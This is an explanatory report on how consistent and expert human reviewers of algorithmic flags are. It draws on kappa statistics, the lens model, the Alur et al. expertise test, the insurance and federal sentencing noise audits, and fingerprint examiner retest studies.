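Agreement among reviewers can be low even when one of them is very good. Suppose 10 percent of flags are wrong. One reviewer in ten overrides exactly the wrong ones, and the other nine each override 10 percent of flags at random. The share of reviewers who override a given flag, p, is then 0.19 for a wrong flag (the expert plus a tenth of the other nine) and 0.09 for a right one. The variance of p across flags is 0.0009. Dividing that by P(1 − P), where P is the overall override rate of 0.1, gives a kappa of 0.01.

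The limit is correct for the average reviewer, whose overrides have a correlation of only 0.1 with the flag being wrong. It doesn't apply to each reviewer separately, so it doesn't show that nobody in the office knows anything. Accepting every flag would give 90 percent accuracy, and the office's overrides reduce this to about 84 percent. If the expert reviewed everything, accuracy would be 100 percent.

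Comparing reviewers in pairs doesn't reveal the expert either, because the expert agrees with the others no more than they agree with one another. But if an auditor gives everyone the same files twice, the expert will make the same decisions both times and the other nine won't. The limit also applies to one person's repeated decisions, so a kappa near 0 between two sittings rules a reviewer out as the expert. A reviewer who always overrides flags on people with a certain surname will also be perfectly consistent, so the auditor still has to check whether the flags the consistent reviewers overrode were wrong, which is far less work than checking every case.

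An audit also misses information that reviewers get from live contact, because they can't make enquiries during it. If the hostel's file doesn't show that it is a hostel, all ten employees may uphold a flag that each would have overridden after a telephone call. The audit would then find no useful overrides, even though the office makes them every day. A low kappa from a file-based audit limits only how much reviewers can get from the file.

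The older evidence on how much live contact adds isn't encouraging. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1943 study of counsellors who predicted the grades of new college students. The counsellors had each student's aptitude score, high school record, interest inventory, personality test, an eight-page form and notes from a preliminary interviewer, and then interviewed the student. An equation that used only the aptitude score and high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. The counsellors may have learned something real in the interviews, but it didn't improve their predictions overall.

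### Pooling a panel of reviewers

When the auditor has correct answers for a sample of cases, a panel can separate noise from shared error. Several reviewers judge each case, and the auditor takes the share who would override it. Their individual quirks partly cancel out, so the share is more reliable than any one decision. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910, gives the reliability of the average of n judgments:

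kappa of the panel = n × kappa / (1 + (n − 1) × kappa)

Kraemer showed that the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability rises as observations are combined, holds approximately for yes/no decisions. In her example, a reliability of 0.40 for one observation rises to 0.67 for three and 0.77 for five. By the same formula, a kappa of 0.44 rises to 0.80 with a panel of five.

If single overrides carry some information, pooling has to increase their correlation with the algorithm's mistakes, by a factor of

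√(n / (1 + (n − 1) × kappa))

With five reviewers and a kappa of 0.44, a correlation of 0.30 with wrong outputs for a single reviewer becomes 0.40 for the panel. An infinitely large panel would reach 0.45, which is 0.30 divided by the square root of kappa and the highest correlation this office could reach by reducing noise. The remaining gap to a perfect correlation comes from mistakes the reviewers share or from facts that none of them have. If the share of the panel that overrides has no correlation with wrong outputs, then whatever the reviewers agree about is irrelevant to whether the algorithm erred.

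*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) illustrates both effects in people working without an algorithm. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using only the patients' scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35. A simple formula that added three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted two reached 0.44. Averaging 29 people removes nearly all the noise, so most of the remaining gap between their average and the formula must come from weaknesses the psychologists shared.

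Pooling reviewers' judgments makes poor use of the hidden expert. If all ten reviewers in that office judge every flag, the share who would override has a correlation of 0.32 with the flag's being wrong, which is three times better than a typical reviewer but far worse than the expert's perfect 1. A majority vote would be even worse, because it would override a wrong flag only if at least five of the other nine reviewers joined the expert by chance, which would happen on fewer than one in 1,000 wrong flags. An auditor who tests a panel should therefore also test each member, if there are enough cases.

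### Replacing a reviewer with a model of the reviewer

A statistical model can remove noise from a single person's judgments. Goldberg built a model of each psychologist by calculating from their ratings how much weight they gave, on average, to each of the 11 scales. He did not use the correct diagnoses to build the models. He then compared each model's accuracy with the psychologist's.

The models were more accurate than the psychologists in 25 of 29 comparisons. Their average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31, against 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72 percent of the time, so their advantage didn't come only from fitting old cases.

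An equation that psychologists call the lens model equation shows why a copy can outperform the original:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here accuracy is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth. Re measures how well the best weighted sum of the recorded facts predicts the truth, and Rs measures how closely the judge's ratings follow his or her own weighted sum of those facts. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of the judge's ratings that these sums leave unexplained. C is above zero if the judge's departures from his or her usual weights contain insight.

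A model of the judge follows the weights perfectly, so its accuracy is G × Re. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Re was 0.46, which gives the model an accuracy of 0.31. Rs was 0.77, so inconsistency reduced this to 0.24. C was 0.08, so the psychologist's insight added back about 0.05, which is most but not all of the accuracy lost to inconsistency. The total is 0.29, or 0.28 with unrounded inputs.

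Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected 78 papers with 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks. People's average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of their models was 0.64. The models were more accurate in every category of task and judge examined. The size of this advantage is less certain than its direction. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* objects that earlier reviews didn't properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in study design, which may have distorted their estimates of how much results vary and why.

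To apply the test to overrides, an auditor fits a model that predicts each reviewer's overrides from the recorded facts, then checks whether the predicted or the actual overrides better identify the algorithm's mistakes. If the predicted overrides do better, the reviewer's departures from their own routine do more harm than good. Economists have made a similar comparison for bail judges. The test is harder to apply to overrides than to Goldberg's task, where every psychologist rated every patient on an 11-step scale, because overrides are rare. If a reviewer overrides 20 of 200 flags, the auditor has very little data for estimating 11 weights.

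A reviewer's departures from routine contain both private information and noise, and comparing the reviewer with the model only shows which has the larger effect. A reviewer who does worse than the model may therefore still have private information. Goldberg's study couldn't have detected private information, because the psychologists saw only the 11 scores that the models used.

In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the average C was 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or infer the facts for themselves, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth take this as a sign that people were using information the researchers had left out of their models. Among tasks with more than three facts to weigh, people were also more accurate when they had to find the facts (0.62) than when the experimenter provided them (0.46). The models' advantage was smaller when people found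 their own facts and when they had more expertise. Reviewers who can make enquiries are more like these people than like Goldberg's psychologists, so an organisation shouldn't assume that a model would beat them.

### Comparing cases with the same recorded facts

Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies that directly compared the accuracy of people and formulas, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the human was clearly better in 8. In most of the studies, the humans had all the information the formula used, and more. These results are strong evidence against letting people replace a good formula, but much weaker evidence about whether people know something the formula doesn't.

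*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows that a person can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that would improve it. In the paper's example, an outcome depends on two variables, and the algorithm sees only one. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is high or low, and judges inconsistently. The algorithm can easily be more accurate than the expert, even though the expert's judgment contains information about the variable the algorithm can't see.

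Their test is for detecting information in the human decisions beyond the recorded facts. The auditor pairs cases whose recorded facts are identical, so no algorithm using only those facts could tell the two apart. The auditor then tosses a coin for each pair and, on heads, swaps the two human decisions. If the decisions contain no such information, the swapped decisions should be about as accurate as the real ones. The auditor repeats this, say, 1,000 times. If the real decisions are more accurate than almost all of the shuffled sets, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

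Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates such a patient's risk from nine facts. It doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a physician can ask. The physicians admitted 86 percent of patients. About 42 percent of patients turned out to need admission, which the researchers defined as needing an urgent procedure, dying within 30 days, or being sent home and returning within 30 days.

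By the usual measures, the score did at least as well as the physicians. The physicians admitted 99 percent of the patients who needed admission, and 55 percent of all their decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have included 98 percent of those patients and been right 60 percent of the time.

The physicians nevertheless passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, swapping the two patients' decisions changed the number of mistakes in only 44. In each of these pairs, only one patient needed admission and the physicians had admitted only one. They chose the right patient in 42 pairs and the wrong one in 2. Randomly swapping decisions within pairs would produce a result that good less than once in 1,000 tries.

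This is good evidence that physicians know things the score omits, but admission itself could make some patients look as though they had needed it. An admitted patient can have an urgent procedure on the ward, while a patient sent home counts as needing admission only after returning or dying. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist decides on procedures and that they could observe readmissions, which reduces the problem. They acknowledge that their method doesn't otherwise allow for decisions that affect outcomes. Their data also come from ordinary admission decisions, not overrides of a recommendation, so the data don't show how physicians would respond to a score-based recommendation to send a patient home.

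*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) discusses a similar test for college advisers, who may act on information about a student that an algorithm doesn't have. The researchers compare the actions recorded in advisers' meeting logs with students' later grades and persistence, among students with the same recorded facts. They treat passing as necessary but not sufficient to show expertise, because some other unrecorded factor could influence both whom advisers help and how those students do. An action that reliably makes students' results worse would also pass. The researchers therefore recommend asking advisers what they relied on.

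The test is useful to an organisation that reviews flags because it uses live decisions, which reflect anything reviewers learned by telephone. It can also detect a single expert among reviewers who otherwise decide at random. Suppose the office with one expert and nine random reviewers handles 2,000 flags with identical recorded facts and pairs them up. On average, about 44 pairs will contain one wrong flag and one right flag, with only one of the two overridden. Reviewers will have overridden the wrong flag in 31 of these pairs and the right one in 13. Chance alone would produce a split that favourable only about once in 200 attempts. The office would learn that someone in it has useful information, which it would not have inferred from a kappa of 0.01.

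But the office has to know whether each flag was wrong, including those that reviewers upheld. DWP may never learn whether a refused request was honest, so it would have to investigate a random sample of refusals, or pay some of them and see what happens. Complicated files are also a problem because few cases with dozens of recorded facts will be identical, and the auditor will have to pair similar ones instead. The reviewers may then be responding to a recorded difference between the paired cases.

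### Whether the variation is unwanted

All of this treats disagreement as a defect, which some critics dispute. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book *Noise* in the *Michigan Law Review*, points out that diversity of thought can improve decisions. *Noise* answers such objections with a definition: "A defining feature of system noise is that it is unwanted." By that definition, useful variety isn't noise, so its existence is no argument against reducing noise.

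According to the review, this definition is evasive because it doesn't explain what makes a difference unwanted, or why lenient judges should count as noisy when average ones don't. The formula for level noise treats severe and lenient judges alike, as equal departures from the average. But an organisation that responds to a noise audit by pulling everyone towards the average has decided that the average is right, and nothing in the audit supports that.

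Some disagreements between reviewers are about values. Suppose two reviewers agree that a flag has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. One thinks that refusing an honest claimant is four times as bad as paying a dishonest one, so pays the claim. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so refuses it. The audit will count a disagreement and kappa will fall, even though both assessed the evidence identically. If the auditor also asks reviewers to estimate the chance that each flag is wrong, their matching estimates will show that they disagree about values.

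The office doesn't have to tolerate the disagreement. The claimant didn't choose the employee, and both employees are applying the same rules for the same department. The department can decide how bad each mistake is and tell them. The definition works well here because few departments would defend a system in which payment depends on the private values of whoever opens the file. It doesn't settle cases where the law deliberately leaves room for individual conscience.

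Differences in expertise are harder to deal with. Only the hidden expert's overrides are valuable, and the office would lose them if it trained the expert to decide like the others. The office also cannot assume that the expert is a veteran, because veterans disagreed as much as everyone else in the audits by Kahneman and colleagues.

The review also points out that some variation is worse than noise. If a few judges are especially harsh towards defendants of colour, the book's scheme classifies this as stable pattern noise, along with harmless quirks. An auditor who reports only the total would miss it. So when an audit finds large differences in how reviewers respond to particular kinds of case, someone has to examine what those differences consist of before deciding whether to remove them, leave them alone or discipline the people responsible.

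## Identical-case experiments in insurance and sentencing

In the best-known noise audits, insurance staff in 2015 and American federal judges in 1974 and 1979 received identical files. None of them was checking an algorithm's output, so the results apply to reviewers of algorithms only by analogy. The closest to direct evidence is a small trial within the 1974 study, in which some judges saw a recommended sentence and others didn't.

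### The insurance audit

Kahneman's interest in noise began with an audit at a large insurance company. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2021) summary of an essay by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 48 underwriters read realistic case summaries and set a premium for each, as they did in their jobs. In a 2018 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman said the policies covered financial firms against fraud, which is expensive and specialised business. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent of their average premium. The median difference was 55 percent, which means the higher premium was about 76 percent above the lower one.

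The audit also covered claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay on a claim. Their median difference was 43 percent, according to strategy+business. In one case, a fair payout for someone hurt in a fall was $20,000. Wladawsky-Berger reports that executives expected two adjusters to differ by $1,000 to $2,000, but that the actual gap was closer to $10,000.

A quote that is too high sends the client to a competitor, and one that is too low may not cover the losses, as Kahneman explained in Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*. He thought the company survived because its competitors were probably noisy too. Estimates of the annual cost of these errors range from hundreds of millions of dollars in strategy+business to billions in Kahneman's interview. These figures rest on executives' opinions about what a wrong price costs, and no published account shows the calculation.

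Kahneman and his co-authors have not named the company or published the case files or individual judgments. The reported figures also vary. In 2016, Kahneman and colleagues gave averages of 48 and 60 percent for two unnamed groups, with single cases ranging from 34 to 70 percent. In 2018 Kahneman gave 50 percent for underwriters and 58 percent for claims staff, and the 2021 book gives 55 and 43 percent. These figures may all come from the same audit. The group that averaged 60 percent had about 50 members, close to the 48 underwriters, and some of the change could come from reporting medians instead of averages. Outsiders can't confirm any of this without the data. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that the book was premature, "still green, not ripe".

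The most serious omission is the average premium for each case. Kahneman said in 2018 that underwriters who differed this much were "absolutely wasting their time" in assessing risk, but the noise index can't establish that. Suppose premiums average $10,000 for a small broker and $200,000 for a large bank. Two underwriters who differ by 55 percent on each would still agree that the bank should pay many times more. A reader would need to know how far apart the cases were to work out how much of the variation came from the risks themselves.

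Averaging the judgments of 12 underwriters would greatly reduce the noise but would not eliminate it, contrary to what Kahneman said. Averaging 12 independent judgments divides their spread by the square root of 12, about 3.5, so two panels of 12 would still typically differ by about 16 percent. Each panel would need about 30 underwriters to reduce that difference to the 10 percent that executives had expected between individuals.

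### Fifty judges and the same reports

The sentencing research is older and much better documented. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, campaigned against unequal sentences. Hidden Brain recounts one of his examples, in which two men cashed counterfeit cheques for less than $60 each, and one got 30 days in prison while the other got 15 years. This comparison can't prove that the judges caused the difference, because the men may have had different records. Earlier statistical studies had the same weakness, since they compared different judges' sentences in different cases.

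Frankel chaired the subcommittee that planned a better test. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent identical files to the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont. All 43 active judges and seven senior ones took part. Each file was a presentence report, in which a probation officer describes the offence and the offender. The judges received five a week for six weeks, and those who got all thirty passed about as many sentences as they normally would in half a year. No judge received a case they had already handled in court. The judges returned 1,442 of the 1,465 reports.

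The first twenty reports were real, with the names, places and dates changed. Probation officers chose cases that a judge wouldn't find unusual. The table gives the range of sentences in seven of these cases, leaving out fines and any probation or parole added to a prison term.

| Offence | Harshest | Median | Most lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate lending and tax evasion | 20 years' prison | 10 years' prison | 3 years' prison |
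| Bank robbery | 18 years' prison | 10 years' prison | 5 years' prison |
| Selling heroin | 10 years' prison | 5 years' prison | 1 year's prison |
| Theft from an interstate shipment | 7½ years' prison | 3 years' prison | 4 years' probation |
| Possessing barbiturates to distribute | 5 years' prison | 2 years' prison | 2 years' probation |
| Moving stolen securities | 3 years' prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |
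| Perjury | 1 year's prison | 2 years' probation | $1,000 fine |

Several judges, not just one or two outliers, gave sentences at each extreme. At least six judges gave the bank robber 15 years or more, and at least six others gave him five. In the extortion case, twelve judges imposed 15 years or more, and twelve imposed eight years or less.

Judges also disagreed about whether to imprison at all. In 16 of the 20 cases, some chose prison and others didn't, while in the remaining four, all of them chose prison. If the extremes are excluded by comparing only the sixth-harshest and sixth-most-lenient sentences in each case, 12 cases are still split. Seventeen judges sent the man who moved stolen securities to prison, and 29 did not. Two judges picked at random would disagree about imprisoning him 48 percent of the time, which is nearly the highest rate possible for a yes/no decision.

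Parole reduced some of the differences in practice. The judges' sentences in the extortion case would have made the man eligible for release after anywhere from one year to six years and eight months. But parole does not remove the disparity when one judge orders prison and another would have ordered probation.

Partridge and Eldridge's twenty cases covered twenty types of crime, including bribery, securities fraud and perjury, which were added because committee members wanted more white-collar offences. The study shows that judges split over prison in many ordinary cases, but because the cases weren't drawn at random, it can't show that they would split in 80 percent of the circuit's cases.

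### Few judges were always harsh

Partridge and Eldridge tested whether a handful of harsh judges had caused the spread, a problem a court could deal with by watching those judges. They ranked the sentences in each of the 13 cases that at least 45 judges had decided, from 1 for the harshest to 50 for the most lenient. A judge who was always in the middle would average 25.5.

A few judges did fit the stereotype. The harshest had an average rank of 5.4 and never ranked lower than about 11th. Partridge and Eldridge considered only that judge and one other to be consistently severe, and only one to be consistently lenient. Of the 50 judges, 29 had averages within three points of the middle, but 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. One judge with an average of 27.0 gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the most lenient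 in another.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of level noise, the differences in judges' general severity. If all judges were equally severe overall, their averages over 13 cases would still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 places, but the actual standard deviation was 6. Once the chance part is removed, level noise accounts for about a tenth of the variation in ranks. The rest is pattern noise and occasion noise, which can't be separated using data from a single sitting.

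However, ranks exaggerate some differences. In the stolen securities case, a judge who gave three years' probation ranked about 30th, and one who gave two years ranked 44th. That one-year difference in probation changed a judge's rank as much as several years of prison did in other cases. Level noise might therefore be a larger share if it were measured in years.

Most of these judges would have looked normal in a comparison of averages. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that leaving out the consistently severe or lenient judges would hardly reduce the disparity.

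Experience did not make judges' sentences more alike. Judges who had been on the bench since 1968 or earlier made up 64 percent of the participants. They gave at least half of the harshest sentences in all 20 cases and at least half of the most lenient in 14. Regular discussion did not seem to create a common approach either. In the Eastern District of New York, judges had to consult two colleagues before passing a real sentence, and all ten who took part had done this for at least two years. When they sentenced alone for the study, they gave the bank robber 5 to 15 years. Consultation may still have made their real sentences more alike, but the study didn't test this.

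Partridge and Eldridge did not think the judges were irrational. They argued that each judge might be able to justify all of his sentences, though this would require "a number of different rational and consistent explanations". That is fair to the judges but doesn't help a defendant, who can't choose which explanation applies. But a judge with a settled philosophy and one who would decide differently next week could give the same 13 sentences. Partridge and Eldridge looked for groups of judges who were harsh in the same cases, as members of a school of thought might be, and hadn't found any by the time they wrote.

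The judges' treatment of guilty pleas gives some reason for doubt. After sentencing a doctor whom a jury had convicted, 47 judges said what they would have done if he had pleaded guilty. Nineteen would have given him a lighter sentence, and 24 would have changed nothing. In another case, the defendant had pleaded guilty, and judges said what they would have given him after a trial. Only 6 of 41 would have given him a heavier sentence. Many judges who rewarded a plea in the first case made no distinction in the second, and Partridge and Eldridge could not explain why. A coherent scheme might treat the two cases differently, but it would have to be complicated.

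### Whether paper defendants are realistic

The judges never met these defendants, and nobody went to prison because of their answers. Partridge and Eldridge took both problems seriously.

They thought that the lack of a meeting with the defendant mattered less. A defendant who made a good impression might get a lower sentence from every judge, which would leave the spread unchanged. To narrow the spread, meetings would have to make harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher, and they saw little reason to expect that. This argument is weaker when a meeting would settle something the file leaves open. Eight of the 49 judges who responded to the case of a woman with a long heroin addiction declined to sentence her without further information, and the rankings leave them out.

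Partridge and Eldridge worried more about the low stakes. They assumed that the judges had taken less care than usual. A few judges had imposed sentences that the law didn't allow. Judges may also find it easier to follow an inclination to be tough when there is no family to hurt, or to risk probation when there are no future victims.

Partridge and Eldridge reasoned that carelessness would matter least where judges had plenty of practice, so they looked separately at eight cases involving familiar offences and at the 32 judges appointed before 1969. The spread was about the same. Sentences in the extortion case still ran from 3 to 20 years, and in the bank robbery case from 5 to 18. Inexperience is therefore an unlikely cause of the spread, but the result is only indirect evidence on whether low stakes caused it, because an experienced judge can also be careless with a hypothetical case.

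The design also left out one source of real disagreement. All the judges read the same report, whereas in court different probation officers might describe the same man differently. On balance, Partridge and Eldridge thought the experiment approximated the circuit's courtrooms reasonably well. That seems roughly right, though the study can't show how much the artificial setting increased or reduced disagreement.

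### The trial of sentencing recommendations

The last ten reports came in two versions, and Partridge and Eldridge randomly divided the judges into two groups, each of which received one version of each report. Two of these cases tested the effect of a sentencing recommendation. In the first, a man had pleaded guilty to making false statements. One group's report recommended probation and a fine, and the other group's had no recommendation. In the second, a man with twelve earlier convictions had pleaded guilty to transporting forged securities, and one group's report recommended three years in prison.

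The task of a judge in this position resembles reviewing an algorithm's output. Someone else has assessed the case and proposed an answer, which the judge can accept or depart from.

Judges who saw a recommended sentence imposed it only slightly more often than judges who didn't. In the forged securities case, seven of the 21 judges who saw the recommendation imposed the recommended sentence, an ordinary three-year term, as did five of the 22 who didn't. Ten of the 21 were more lenient than the recommendation and at least three were harsher. In both groups, some judges gave the man five years in prison and others gave him three years' probation. Partridge and Eldridge found no statistically significant difference between the groups in either case, and no significant tendency for the recommendation to pull sentences towards the middle.

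The trial was too small to rule out such a pull. With about 20 judges in each group, the statistical test could detect only a gap of roughly 40 percentage points or more somewhere in the distribution, such as 70 percent of one group giving less than three years and 30 percent of the other. The recommended three years was also the median sentence without advice, so the gap would have been only about 45 points even if every judge had followed the recommendation. If only half of the outlying judges had adopted it, the test would almost certainly have missed the effect.

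Groups of this size were large enough to detect a large effect. In a gambling case, one group of judges read that the defendant's earlier arrests had led to three convictions, and the other read that they had led to one conviction and a small fine. Nine of the 23 sentences in the first group were harsher than any in the second, a significant difference. Yet the judges within each group disagreed about as much as before, so a fact can change what reviewers do on average without making them more consistent.

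The result is also hard to apply to algorithms because the recommendations came from a fictitious chief probation officer, James E. Miller, whom none of the judges had any reason to trust. Partridge and Eldridge pointed out that judges might give more weight to officers they knew. A reviewer who has worked with a risk score for years may likewise rely on it far more than these judges relied on Miller. The trial does show that reviewers can still disagree a great deal after seeing a clear recommendation if they feel free to ignore it.

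### Sixteen scenarios and 208 judges

In *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues measured disagreement among federal judges across the country. In late 1979, interviewers visited 264 judges and showed each one 16 short scenarios, each with seven facts about a bank robbery or a fraud. In one robbery, a weapon had caused serious injury, and the offender was aged 18 to 24, had no record, followed the lead of others, took less than $1,000 and pleaded guilty. The judges said how long the offender should actually serve, so their answers didn't depend on guesses about parole.

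The main analysis covers 208 judges. Their average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random differed by more than three and a half years on average, according to the essay that Wladawsky-Berger quotes. Clancy and colleagues divided the variance in the judges' decisions into three parts.

| Decision | Due to the case | Due to the judge | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
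| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The middle column is level noise, because it comes from some judges giving harsher sentences than others across all 16 scenarios. The last column is harder to interpret because it shows interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, and only some interactions are disagreements.

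Two facts of a case can interact even when all the judges agree. Accomplices got 5.6 years on average after a guilty plea and 6.7 after a trial, but for principal offenders the order was reversed, at 8.0 years after a plea and 7.6 after a trial. Every judge could have followed this pattern. An interaction between the judge and a fact means that judges disagree about how much that fact matters. If one judge adds four years for robbery and another adds one, they disagree about how serious robbery is, and this disagreement is pattern noise.

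Clancy and colleagues say that their 34 percent mixes the two kinds and is mostly disagreement between judges. Their figures suggest that practically all of it is disagreement. Sixteen scenarios have 16 average sentences, and so 15 independent differences between them. Dividing the published sum of squares for the case by its mean square also gives 15, so the case's 45 percent already includes every difference between those averages. If judges agree on how two facts combine, their agreement shows up in the averages, and so in the 45 percent. The 34 percent therefore comes from judges responding differently to the same scenarios, together with any randomness on the day.

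On this reading, 55 percent of the variance in prison terms is noise, and a little under two-fifths of that noise is level noise, meaning differences in judges' general severity. This share is much larger than the tenth suggested by the ranks in the 1974 study, partly because a judge who regularly adds several years has more effect on a measure of time than on a ranking.

The decision to imprison is the closest match for a reviewer's decision to override. Clancy and colleagues called the disparity in this decision modest because judges' general severity accounted for only 10 percent of the variance. But if the analysis of this decision worked in the same way, the 53 percent attributed to interactions is also disagreement. The case would then explain only 37 percent of the variance, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.37, and level noise, the 10 percent from general severity, would be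 only about a sixth of the total noise.

#### What the judges disagreed about

Judges disagreed most about the offence itself. Differences in how they treated robbery compared with fraud accounted for 11.7 percent of the variance in prison terms, and differences in how much weight they gave a criminal record accounted for 4.8 percent. Differences over four other facts accounted for between 1.0 and 2.3 percent each, bringing the total to 22.8 percent.

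Some of that total must be due to chance, because fitting a separate weight for each judge on each fact always absorbs some random scatter, which here would be a little over 1 percent per fact. Only the figures for offence and record are far above that level. After an allowance for chance, roughly 15 of the 34 points seem to come from judges applying personal weights, and the study gives no basis for attributing the other 19 to any stable view.

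This partly supports the idea that each judge follows their own scheme. Judges who treated robbery as far worse than fraud tended to do so throughout the interview. Clancy and colleagues did not ask anyone to sentence the same scenario twice, so it is unknown whether the judges would have done the same a month later.

Judges also said what they hoped to achieve in four of the scenarios. A majority named the same goal in only 4 of the 16, choosing deterrence of other people in three and rehabilitation in the fourth. Where goals made a clear difference to the prison term, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets usually gave the longest terms, and those who hoped to rehabilitate usually gave the shortest. Reviewers who differ in this way disagree about policy, and giving them more information about each case won't settle the disagreement. However, the judges stated their goals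 only after choosing a sentence, so some may have been justifying that choice.

#### Thin files and extreme cases

Seven facts are far fewer than a judge normally has. Clancy and colleagues accept that fuller files might have removed some of the disagreement, and describe their figures as indications rather than precise measures. They defend the design by citing research in which sentencing and parole officials relied on no more than about five factors. The 1974 study is a better defence, because its judges had complete presentence reports and still disagreed widely, so a lack of information can't explain all of the disagreement.

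Some evidence also suggests that judges treated the scenarios like real cases. Clancy and colleagues compared their results with a separate analysis of actual sentences. For bank robbery, four facts had the same order of importance in both: prior record, age, role in the crime and plea. For fraud, age mattered less in the real sentences. The comparison suggests that the judges' average priorities were realistic, but it doesn't show that judges disagree as much in court as they did on the scenarios.

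The scenarios used extreme values, which limits how far the percentages apply elsewhere. Offenders had either no arrests or twelve, and the crimes involved either less than $1,000 or more than $100,000. Such large contrasts increase the share of variance that comes from the case. If every scenario had been a fraud by a first offender, the case would have accounted for a smaller share and noise for a larger one, even with the same judges. The cases an algorithm flags may be similarly alike, since they have all passed the same threshold. Reviewers as consistent as these judges could therefore have a lower kappa on flagged cases.

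## Studies in which the same case is reviewed again

The judges in the 1974 and 1979 studies sentenced each case once, so those studies couldn't separate a judge's settled views from day-to-day inconsistency. To do that, a researcher has to give people a case they have already decided, without telling them that it is a repeat. Some live cases can't be repeated this way, so a second design sends two people to the same case and has them record their findings separately.

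Almost all the evidence from both designs comes from people who saw no recommendation from an algorithm, so it applies to reviewers of automated decisions only by analogy. The closest analogy is fingerprint examination, because examiners often compare prints that a computer search has selected.

### What a reversal rules out

When two employees disagree about a flag, each may be following a sensible rule of their own. Giving one employee the same file twice tests whether that employee follows a stable rule. If the employee overrides a fraud flag in March and upholds it on the identical file in May, a stable rule can't have produced both decisions. The employee may have missed a document, weighed the same facts differently or adopted a new rule, but in each case the claimant's payment depended on when the file was reviewed.

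A reviewer who reverses a decision on seeing the same case again may still follow some rules. For example, someone who overrides 20 flags, then overrides only 12 of them on a second pass, may have a firm reason for those 12.

### Fingerprint examiners after seven months

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each that they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them the pairs were repeats. Each pair consisted of a latent print, like those found at crime scenes, and a print from a known finger. Some pairs came from the same finger, and the others were lookalikes that the researchers had found by searching an FBI database of about 580 million fingers. An examiner judging a lookalike is in a similar position to someone reviewing an automated flag, since a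 computer has proposed a match that may be wrong.

Examiners changed their decision in 91 (14 percent) of 645 repeat reviews of lookalike pairs. Every change was between ruling the finger out and reaching no conclusion. These counts give a kappa of 0.64 between an examiner's first and second decisions. For pairs from the same finger, examiners repeated 236 of 265 correct identifications. Of the other 29, 20 became "no conclusion", and in nine the examiner ruled out the person they had correctly identified the first time.

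On the lookalike pairs, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70 percent as often as they disagreed with colleagues. By the method described earlier for splitting the noise in overrides, occasion noise was therefore about 70 percent of the total, and it would remain even if a laboratory sent all such pairs to a single examiner.

Examiners repeated their mistakes much less often than their correct decisions. The retest included 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly ruled out the true source of a print. Examiners repeated 68 of these errors, or 30 percent. They made the correct identification in 47 cases and reached no conclusion in the other 111. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have repeated 19 percent of the errors. The rate is lower for a different examiner partly because some examiners make far more of these errors than others, so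 a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be more accurate than the examiner who made the error.

This is encouraging for offices that could review some flags a second time, but the second reviewer would have to work without seeing the first decision. In most fingerprint laboratories, the person who verifies a match already knows what the first examiner concluded.

### Borderline cases

Examiners mostly changed their minds on pairs of prints that had also divided them as a group. They had initially been unanimous about whether to make an identification on 257 of the 389 pairs from the same finger. In the retest, at least one examiner changed their mind on 2 of those 257 pairs and on 44 of the other 132.

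The examiners were also less likely to repeat decisions they had rated as difficult. They repeated 92 percent of the identifications they had rated as easy or of medium difficulty, but only 69 percent of those rated difficult. For exclusions, the figures were 88 and 70 percent. An auditor can therefore learn something useful by asking reviewers how difficult each case was, although the examiners didn't always repeat even the easier decisions.

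Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to having to sort a continuous judgment into categories. Suppose an employee overrides a flag whenever it seems more likely than not to be wrong, and the employee's impression of any file shifts by about 5 percentage points from day to day. The employee will make the same decision every time about a flag that seems 80 percent likely to be wrong, but will often change the decision about one that seems 52 percent likely to be wrong. This inconsistency is more forgivable because the employee's rule hasn't changed, but an override in such a close case still provides little information about the file.

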